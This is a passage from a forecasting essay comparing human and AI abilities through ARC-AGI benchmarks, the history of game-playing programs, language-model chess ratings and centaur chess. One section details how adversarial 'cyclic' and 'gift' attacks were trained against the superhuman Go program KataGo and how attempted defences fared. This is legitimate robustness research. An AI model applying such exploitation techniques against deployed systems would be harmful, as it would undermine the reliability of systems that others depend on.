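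These are good reasons to distrust a high score, but weaker reasons to expect a particular failure to last. The kiwi problems show how models of the time read a question, and developers can train later models on similar traps. Mitchell also cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. That was a failed forecast about jobs, which depend on much more than how well a machine reads scans. Trouble connecting tasks would be harder to fix with more training data, because each workplace connects them differently.

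The strongest recent evidence against AI skills improving together comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. Those models already scored high on many other benchmarks, so whatever general ability they had did not carry over to this one.

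By November the gap had almost gone. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes ARC Prize's verified results, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Both Astra results used the same model, so the difference of roughly 30 points came from the software around it. The 100% score is the relevant one for forecasting what a whole system can do, but the standard setup is fairer for comparing models.

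The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that this kind of AI can explore an unfamiliar environment. They are weaker evidence against Toner's view, because a computer can check whether a player has solved a game, and developers knew exactly which test to aim for. The test also doesn't involve opponents, missing context or years of delay.

People who expect gaps to disappear often reply that AI will soon do AI research and repair its own weaknesses. That could happen if models' weaker research skills improve before the other gaps close, or if people can supply those skills in the meantime. METR's results suggest that models are still weak at choosing what to study and designing good tests, which are both part of AI research.

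### How long a gap takes to close

Part of this dispute can be measured by timing how long gaps between people and AI last. A gap opens when someone publishes a test that people can do and the leading models fail, and it closes when a public AI system first reaches a level fixed in advance, such as the average human score. The time between is the gap's *closing time*. Anyone who records it also has to state whether adapted setups count. The table applies this measure to several gaps. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the 3% starting score on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test that preceded ARC-AGI-3, and Mowshowitz gives the later score.

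| Gap | First reading | Later reading | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Google models only | Test published in 2019 | Above the human average, November 2025 | About 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 18 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 100%, November 2026 | About 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, November 2026 | Still open after 8 months |
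| Storing new memories, in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile | 0 out of 10, GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0 out of 10, GPT-5 (August 2025) | Still open after 29 months |

The measured gap depends heavily on the starting date. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, and Gemini 3 Pro passed that average about eight months later. Counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro would make a six-year gap look like eight months.

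The time taken to close the gap fell from years to months across the three ARC tests. But the same organisation designed all three, each has answers that a computer can check, and developers treated them as prominent targets. These times probably show how fast a gap can close when developers try hard, so they are a poor guide to how long a weakness will last when developers neglect it or a computer can't check the answers.

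Leaving out gaps that are still open would also make progress look too fast. ARC-AGI-2 and the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3 closed in an average of 13 months at most. The memory gap had lasted at least 29 months when Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, so including it raises the average to about 18 months even if it closed the next day. A forecaster can avoid choosing gaps by their outcome by listing them while they are open and timing them until they close. METR's test-design task would be a good addition. It began in November 2026 with no useful designs, and no computer can mark the answers.

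## What does the history of game-playing programs show?

Games have the longest record of machines overtaking people, with dates and scores that show how programs went from beginner's play to play that no person can match. We can also use this record to check, at each stage, how much of the skill in one game carried over to the next.

### Forty-nine years of chess

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a typical beginner to above the best human rating, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress. In 1957, the first complete chess program seems to have played at about 800 Elo, which AI Impacts treats as a typical beginner's rating. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, higher than the 2882 that was the best rating any person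 had reached by 2020.

The starting date is poorly supported because it comes from a graph by Moravec, who gave no source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, but AI Impacts chose the later date to avoid overstating the length of the crossing. The end date is better supported, although the Swedish ratings come mostly from games between programs and may not match human ratings exactly. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list and puts the program Shredder 9 above the human level by 2005.

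Matches between people and leading programs show how gradual the change was:

| Year | Program | Human opponent | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | David Levy, International Master | Lost 1½–3½ |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Lost 0–2 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Lost 2–4 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Won 3½–2½ |
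| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | Drew 4–4 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov, former champion | Drew 3–3 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams, ranked seventh | Won 5½–½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | Won 4–2 |

Deep Thought became the first chess program to beat a grandmaster in a tournament when it defeated Bent Larsen in November 1988. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came 17 years later, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in November 2005. A long period in which both sides win games is likely under the Elo formula, because a player rated 200 points below an opponent still has an expected score of 0.24 points a game. A program's first famous victory is therefore an early sign of superiority, but it often comes before the program is the stronger player.

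AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue's often-cited win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 didn't make it the stronger player overall. The conditions also favoured the machine, because IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games and modify the program between rounds, while Kasparov had seen none of its recent games. IBM refused a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue.

Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed people, and they needed far less computing power. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires, playing at a rating of about 2900. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had examined 200 million. By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish rating list was rated 3558.

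Almost nothing that made Deep Blue good at chess helped with anything else. The machine searched through possible moves on purpose-built chips and judged positions by rules its engineers had written for chess, so it couldn't have played draughts. Programmers could reuse the general idea of searching ahead, but they had to supply new knowledge for each game.

### From one game to the next

Hand-written rules worked badly in Go, where even strong players find it hard to explain why a position is good. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. The last stage, from a first win over a professional to clear superiority, took 19 months. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat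 the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0.

AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, needed only the rules. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses both to explore promising lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

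DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method to learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Training took nine hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised processors. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading engine, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so skill at one game did not transfer to another. For forecasting, this means that several superhuman skills can appear within days of one another even though no single system has more than one of them.

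The method also did not extend to games with hidden information, such as poker, where a player has to bluff and the right play depends on what the opponent believes. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, used *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays itself repeatedly, records how much better each alternative would have done at every decision (the "regret"), and shifts towards the alternatives with the most regret. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. An earlier Carnegie Mellon program had lost to professionals in 2015. In January 2017 Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, by 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

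StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then trained in a league that included agents trained only to find its weaknesses. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each. One of them later won a game against a version that had to move its view around the map as people do. By October 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, using a separately trained agent for each of the game's three races. It had reached a high professional level but was not clearly better than the best players. This came 21 years after the first StarCraft went on sale with a built-in computer opponent.

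### Cicero's two halves

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, mixes strategy with conversation. Seven players negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta published Cicero, which joined a language model to a planning module. On each turn the parts work together as follows:

1. A network trained on human games predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
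2. The planner repeatedly revises these predictions. It looks for moves that do better for each player, with a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make.
3. The planner passes on an *intent*: the moves Cicero plans to make, and the moves it wants from the player it is writing to.
4. The language model writes messages that fit the intent. Meta had trained it on messages from past games, each labelled with the moves it seemed to refer to.
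5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much.

Replies from other players change the predictions, so the cycle starts again.

Cicero played at a strong human level, but not a superhuman one, in 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equal players would average 14.3%. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five.

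Cicero combined two different skills, planning and negotiation, in one game, which Deep Blue and AlphaZero could not do. But the two skills may not have contributed equally. Researchers who later ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people found that it outplayed them on the board but was much less good at persuading and deceiving them. Combining the skills also depended on the game. An intent in Diplomacy is a short list of legal moves, which a planner can produce and a language model can take as input. In a business negotiation nobody has a complete list of moves, so Cicero's planner would have had nothing to search.

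### Language models without an engine

Each of AlphaZero's networks played one game extremely well. A general-purpose language model can use the same network that writes its prose and code to attempt any game whose moves it can write down, but it usually plays much worse than a specialised program.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, estimates how well such models play chess without an engine. It uses the scale of the chess website Lichess and rates models from games against one another and against programs of known strength. The models receive the position and earlier moves as text. They get one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. These are some of its ratings from mid-November 2026:

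| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
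| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 33–262 | 83 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's chess rating is nearly 2,100 points higher than that of o1, an early reasoning model released 23 months earlier. Chess programs took 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to gain about as many points. This comparison overstates the language models' progress, because the scales differ and o1 started below the level of random play, which the leaderboard fixes at 400. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, rated 1643, also came out before o1, so the best rating of any language model rose by only 600 points in a little over three years. Still, reasoning models crossed most of the amateur range in two years, although their developers put most of their effort into other skills.

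Progress has not been steady. The three-year-old GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct still has a higher chess rating than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far better at almost everything else. The older model's training data probably included many written-out chess games. A skill can evidently weaken from one generation to the next if developers don't deliberately maintain it, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a model has every strength of its predecessors.

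The ratings are rough. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) also uses the Lichess scale and puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, almost 500 points higher than the leaderboard does. Its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2201, is close to the leaderboard's 2178. OpenAI's older o3 has 1334 on the leaderboard, but on its lowest reasoning setting it reached only 758 in *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark of over 50 models with its own scale. Despite these differences, all the results show that no general model playing unaided is near the best people. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730.

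Chess is also only one game. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced that the company's public tournament for models would add Werewolf, in which players talk to work out who among them has a secret role. Models in the tournament play other models, so a high rank is not evidence that a model can beat people.

### What changes when a model can use an engine

Stockfish is free, runs on a laptop and plays chess far better than any person. A language model that is allowed to run it needs only to describe the position correctly and copy the engine's move. The model's play then improves by well over a thousand rating points with no change to the model itself, so a score measured without tools would be a very poor forecast of how well the combined system plays.

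Models can also build tools they lack. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes two games by GPT-5.6 Sol against Stockfish at skill level 8 out of 20. In the first, the model chose each move itself, lost a pawn and then a knight, and lost the game. By the second, it had written a chess engine and saved it in its library. The engine chose every move and won by checkmate on move 42. Two games can't establish a rating, but they show programming skill substituting for chess skill, since the model itself was still a poor player.

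Chess engines written by AI agents vary greatly in strength. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), the typical agent-built engine is rated 1400 to 1700, about the same as an ordinary club player. The strongest were written in Java and Rust, and some in obscure languages were too slow to rate. Engines can be much stronger when a person directs the work. In *Sable 1.6*, Dylan (2026) presents an engine written by Anthropic's Claude and rates it at about 3200 on a scale for chess programs.

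Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two kinds of network more closely, connecting a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, so that the language model could read the chess network's internal signals while it wrote. They trained it first to answer simple questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check, then to recommend and explain moves. In each of seven further rounds, the model analysed the positions that would follow its favoured moves, combined those analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's.

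Combining the two skills weakened both. The chess network alone is rated 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). By the Elo formula, it would score about 84% against the combined model. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave the combined model's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and gave its own explanations 3.61. Some of the combined model's explanations included tactics that weren't on the board.

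The researchers removed the chess network from an early version of the model, before the seven rounds of improvement, and that version lost all 32 of its games. Novaknown's headline overstates this result by saying that the model rates 514 without the network. Another model that lost all 32 of its games also received 514, so the figure seems to be just the rating that such a result produces.

Skills are easy to combine in chess because the model's task and the right tool are always obvious. A chess engine also needs no context beyond the position and the rules. Few tools for business strategy or diplomacy are as strong or as easy to call.

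### Beating a superhuman Go program

A program can be far stronger than every professional and still have a weakness that a mediocre opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see or change the network's weights.

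A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind. The attacker trained with 0.13% of the computation KataGo had needed, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program and found a much deeper flaw. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only a move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough search to beat any person. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour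 on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of the time.

The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is bad at Go and even amateurs beat it. Elo ratings can't represent a loop like this. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, which would make the attacker by far the best player in the world.

People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the attack against several more programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among those vulnerable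 to it.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further and tried two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which looks for local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The transformer played at professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks.

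| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Cyclic | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | Cyclic | 72% |
| May 2023, practised against cyclic positions | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% |
| May 2023, practised against cyclic positions | 100,000 | Retrained cyclic | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more practice | 512 | New "gift" attack | 91% |
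| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 65% |
| December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 27% |
| May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | New cyclic | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Last round's attacker | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking back the stone it needs.

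The defences worked against attacks KataGo had already faced. After nine rounds it beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computation used for KataGo still beat it. The new attacks look to a person like slight variations on the old ones, and a novice can learn to avoid them all. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only faces an opponent that plays as it does may never have to learn about such positions.

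The table also shows some progress in defending KataGo. Attackers now win less often when KataGo searches deeply, and they need more training to win at all. Wang and colleagues think giving KataGo much more practice might make attacks require too much training to be practical.

### Does the weakness matter?

One reply is that people would probably never have found this weakness themselves. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it every day. Finding the cyclic attack required training a program against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. A company facing a powerful AI system might not have a copy to practise on.

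Discovering the attack does take effort, but only once. Pelrine was able to learn it from game records and use it against programs that the attacking program had never trained against. He did much better against them than the attacking program itself, which won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An organisation that wanted to beat a closed system could therefore look for weaknesses in an open one and hope that they also work on the closed one.

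Another reply is that people have exploitable habits too. In 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against Deep Fritz. Programs can also predict how people play. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compares three programs that estimate which move a player of a given rating will choose, two of which also predict how long the player will think. But predicting a habit is easier than using it to win reliably. Nobody can train an attacker over millions of games against one unchanging person, so we don't know how a champion would do against such an attacker.

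People have two advantages over a fixed program. They usually change their play after losing the same way twice, and they don't all have the same weaknesses. If an AI system's strength comes from running thousands of copies of one program, it lacks that variety, because the copies all fail in the same way. Developers can reduce the first advantage by letting a system learn as it goes. Each night during its 2017 match, Libratus improved its replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most successfully to probe for weaknesses.

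Chess also shows that some weaknesses disappear as programs get stronger. In 2002 Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz by aiming for slow advantages beyond the program's search. He took the same approach in 2006 and got four draws and no wins. In Go, however, additional strength and search reduced the weakness without removing it. A forecaster can't tell from average results which kind of weakness a system has, so any contest meant to detect a general strategic advantage should give the human side time to probe a copy of the system beforehand.

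### How far games resemble other contests

Games are easier for machines than most contests between organisations. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing ten a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero could do this because a computer can simulate chess perfectly with very little computation. Nobody can simulate a merger or an election campaign nearly as well, and organisations get few chances to practise either.

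A finished game also has an immediate and undisputed result, unlike a business strategy. AlphaZero's short training time is therefore a poor guide to how long the same method would take to learn business strategy.

Fixed rules also protect the stronger player. Kasparov had to play Deep Blue at chess, while rivals in business and politics can switch to a contest that suits them better. A machine facing such rivals would need to notice the switch and be good at the new contest too. Deep Blue could do neither, but a language model with a chess engine could at least read the new rules and look for another tool.

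## How long did people add anything to chess engines?

By about 2005 the best chess programs were stronger than any person, but a person working with a program could still play better than the program alone. Chess players call such a pair a *centaur*, and the word now also covers any person and AI system that act as one player or worker. The *marginal human contribution* is how much the result changes when a person joins an AI system that could act alone. If it is positive, the person is making up for some weakness in the system. Once it falls to zero, the system's owner can get equally good results without the person.

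### From León to freestyle

The first public centaur match took place in León, Spain, in June 1998. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, played six games, and each player had a computer and an hour on the clock. They tied 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

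No program played alone at León, so the match could not show whether either player improved on the software. Freestyle tournaments allowed that comparison because a team could consist of any number of people and computers, and some entrants let an engine play on its own. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these events, the PAL/CSS tournaments, from 2005 to 2008.

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first freestyle chess tournament. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, typical of club players, but they beat a team that included a Russian grandmaster in the final. They used three ordinary computers and several commercial programs. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" could beat a strong computer, or even a strong player who used a computer less well.

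This is a lot to conclude from one tournament, which people remember because the result was surprising. An entry running the supercomputer Hydra won the next event. The record of Anson Williams, a London engineer with no formal chess rating, is better evidence for Kasparov's view. Gwern's *Miscellaneous*, a pseudonymous writer's collection of notes that includes an "obituary" for centaur chess, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying that Williams's team won 23 games, drew 27 and lost one across four freestyle tournaments. That is a score of 72%, or an Elo lead of about 160 points over opponents who mostly had computers too.

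### What the person did

Much of the work came before the game. Nelson Hernandez, Williams's teammate, prepared openings between tournaments and did almost nothing during play. Good preparation let the team steer the game into positions that it had already analysed for hours and the opponent had not.

During the game, the person ran several engines and compared the moves they recommended. If the engines recommended different moves, the person decided which to trust or had one search a particular line more deeply. An engine on its own divided its time by fixed rules, so a person who could see which decision was difficult could use the same computer more efficiently. Cramton and Stephen also sometimes played moves that their programs rated poorly when they thought this would unsettle an opponent.

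People could do well at freestyle without being great chess players. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka and won two of the PAL/CSS events, thought the main talent was processing information quickly, and that some people picked it up within 20 hours of practice. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura did poorly at freestyle, and Cowen thought this was because he trusted the machines too little.

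Freestyle players disagreed about how much people added to engines. Dagh Nielsen, who won one of the events, put teams at least 300 Elo points above engines alone. A few years later Hernandez put the advantage at 100 to 150 points. By the Elo formula, a team with a 300-point advantage would score about 85% against an unaided engine, and a team with a 100- to 150-point advantage would score 64 to 70%. Both estimates are impressions from people who were good at freestyle and enjoyed it, so they may be too high.

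### Regan's comparison of 1,699 performances

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan judged the moves instead of the results. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines from the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. A performance is one player's moves in one event or block of games, with at least 100 moves. Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse each position to a fixed depth, and then calculated three things:

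- *Move-matching* is the percentage of moves that were Stockfish's own first choice.
- *Average error* is how much worse the moves played were than Stockfish's choice, in units of roughly one pawn.
- *Scaled error* is similar, but counts a mistake for less when one side is already well ahead, because players make larger errors in such positions.

Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places for move-matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They would have taken about half if the two groups had been equally good and equally varied. But on both measures of error, the teams took slightly less than half of the top places.

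Both results can be right. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 65 moves out of 100 and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the others, an average error of 0.035 pawns. Another matches on only 60 but loses just 0.05 pawns on each of the rest, an average of 0.02. The first player finds the top move more often, but the second makes smaller mistakes. Average error is probably a better guide to who wins, because move-matching counts a harmless alternative the same as a losing blunder.

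Move-matching may also favour teams because they consult several engines, which has little to do with human insight. A team will tend to play moves those engines agree on, and another strong engine is likely to choose the same moves. The person would then be adding something, but a program that polled the same engines might add it too.

The error comparison has a different flaw, which works against the teams. Regan traces their failure to break even to the CEGT matches, where engines did much better on error than in the other computer events. In a 60-move game, those engines had at least 180 minutes each, while freestyle players had between 75 and 120.

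Regan first ran the study with Rybka 3 as the judge. Many of the teams had used older versions of Rybka, which could have biased the judge in their favour, so he repeated the study with Stockfish 4. Only an ancestor of that engine had existed when the teams played. Stockfish 4 still spent far less time on each move than the players had. Regan argues that it can measure the overall quality of play anyway, much as a net can compare how many particles two bodies of water contain even if most slip through. But if a person found a better move than Stockfish's, the study would count it as an error.

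Lists of the top 100 also favour whichever group varies more, even if its average is no higher. The study is therefore good evidence that the best freestyle teams played differently from engines, and often very well, but it does not show that adding a person to a given engine, with the same computer and time, made it win more.

### The advantage shrinks

Later events came closer to that test, and the people in them made little difference:

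| Year | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Freestyle Battle, games between centaurs and unattended engines | Centaurs scored 82–70 |
| 2014 | Nakamura with an old version of Rybka, against Stockfish | Stockfish won 3–1 |
| 2015 | Grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky with the 2008 Rybka, against Stockfish | Stockfish won 3½–½ |
| 2015 | Ultimate Chess Championship, final | 25 draws in 28 games; a centaur came first with one win |
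| 2015 | Centaur Weekend tournaments | Centaurs won 8 of 70 games, engines 8 of 140 |
| 2017 | Ultimate Challenge | An engine came first; the best centaur was third |

The Freestyle Battle has the most useful sample. A score of 82–70 is 54%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 27 points (Gwern gives 52, apparently because of an arithmetic error). With 152 games, most of them draws, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 60 points.

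In the first 96 of these games, centaurs scored 65% with White, who moves first, and about 44% with Black, according to the organiser, Arno Nickel. He concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. The unattended engines also played from opening books that people had prepared, so the comparison measures only what people added beyond those books.

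The two grandmasters' matches are easier to interpret because we can calculate what the older engine should have scored alone. In Naroditsky's match, Rybka was about 240 rating points weaker than Stockfish, so its expected score over four games was 0.8, and the pair scored 0.5. In Nakamura's match, the difference was about 200 rating points, which gives an expected score of 0.96, and the pair scored 1. Eight games are too few to rule out a small human contribution, but neither grandmaster came close to making up for an engine six or seven years out of date. Naroditsky also had little experience of playing with an engine's help.

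Engines have since become far stronger than even the best human players. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that an engine beat Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast games despite starting each game without a knight. A player that much weaker than the engine will seldom be right to overrule it.

In 2017 Kasparov still thought that a centaur team with the right operator could beat the strongest engines. The result of that year's Ultimate Challenge is evidence against his view, but a single tournament can't settle the question, just as the amateurs' win in 2005 didn't.

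### When every game is a draw

Correspondence chess should be where people can add something to engines for longest. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use engines, and they have days for each move, so they have time to research positions that an engine misjudges.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how players used to find moves that engines missed. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, beat the Russian correspondence champion in a 2017 event with a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. Both people and engines had overlooked the move because it seems to lose a piece in a shallow search, and White's winning position becomes clear only several moves later. In another game, Edwards aimed for an endgame whose value engines of the time could not calculate.

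Edwards thinks neural-network engines, which came into general use in about 2021, ended most of this. Hans Berliner had won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He believes the main hope left for people is to manoeuvre very slowly in blocked positions, where a plan may take longer to work than an engine can see. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov and spent 37 moves coaxing a single pawn forward. The next step needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw, so Edwards had to try something else. The game still ended in a draw.

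*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that 126 of the 136 games in the next final, the 33rd championship, ended in draws. The other ten were wins only because a former champion, A. S. Dronov, died during the event. The ten opponents whose games he left unfinished now share the title. If 2.4% of games at this level had a winner, 126 games would all be draws only about one time in 20.

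Every player in the final was a centaur, so we can't use the results to judge whether people still add anything to an engine alone. The results do show that differences between the people no longer matter, since a careful researcher and someone who copied the engine's moves would apparently have tied.

Alternatively, people may still improve the play, but draws hide it. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an opponent who makes no serious mistake can't be beaten. This may have happened in Edwards's game against Osipov, where Edwards's plan seems to have been beyond the engines of the time, but the table shows only a draw. To separate the two explanations, an organiser could start games from positions where one side is already in difficulty, and have the same engine play them with and without a person.

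For anyone who cares about winning, though, an improvement that never changes a result is worth nothing. Outside chess, the kind of small human improvement that makes no difference in a drawn game might still add to a company's earnings or a laboratory's discoveries, because there is always more to earn or discover.

Players have been slow to give up. Entries to the federation's norm tournaments, where players qualify for titles, rose by 6% in 2024, although Tani could find only 15 people for the 34th final instead of the usual 17 and doubts that the 35th can fill its places. Many people play for enjoyment, so participation is a poor measure of whether they add anything to the engines' play.

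### Where should the next dollar go?

*Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2023) divides the history of any field into three periods. In the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may help a little. In the *cyborg period*, people and AI have different strengths, and teams of both beat either alone. In the *AI period*, people add nothing or make the result worse. A field might pass through the cyborg period very quickly, skip it, or never leave it. Kulveit and colleagues placed chess in the AI period and, as of 2023, programming in the cyborg period.

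A person can make a chess engine's play worse by overruling it when it is right. Some readers of the post objected that the person could always play the engine's move, but that rules out harm only if the person never overrules the engine. Suppose a player overrules it ten times in a game, gaining 0.3 pawns once and losing 0.1 pawns each of the other nine times. The team ends up 0.6 pawns worse off. To help, the player would have had to know in advance which one of the ten moves to insist on.

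A comment under the post proposes telling the periods apart by asking how best to split a $1,000 project budget between people and AI. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, the best split includes both, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, moving even one dollar from AI to people makes the result worse.

This is a stricter test than asking whether people help, because it counts what else the money could buy. In chess the alternative is a faster computer. Gwern assumes that doubling an engine's computing power adds about 50 Elo points, and at that rate each estimate of the centaur's advantage has a price in hardware:

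| Estimate | Centaur's advantage (Elo) | Computing power that would add as much |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, around 2010 | 300 | 64 times |
| Hernandez, around 2013 | 100–150 | 4 to 8 times |
| Freestyle Battle, 2014 | About 27 | 1.5 times |

The rate of 50 points is rough, and it probably falls as draws become more common. Even so, replacing Nielsen's centaur would have taken 64 computers instead of one, so a skilled operator was probably good value. By 2014, a computer 1.5 times as fast would have been enough. By the budget test, then, chess had probably entered the AI period while people still helped a little. Employers who follow the same logic would stop paying for human help before it became useless.

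### A decade or two

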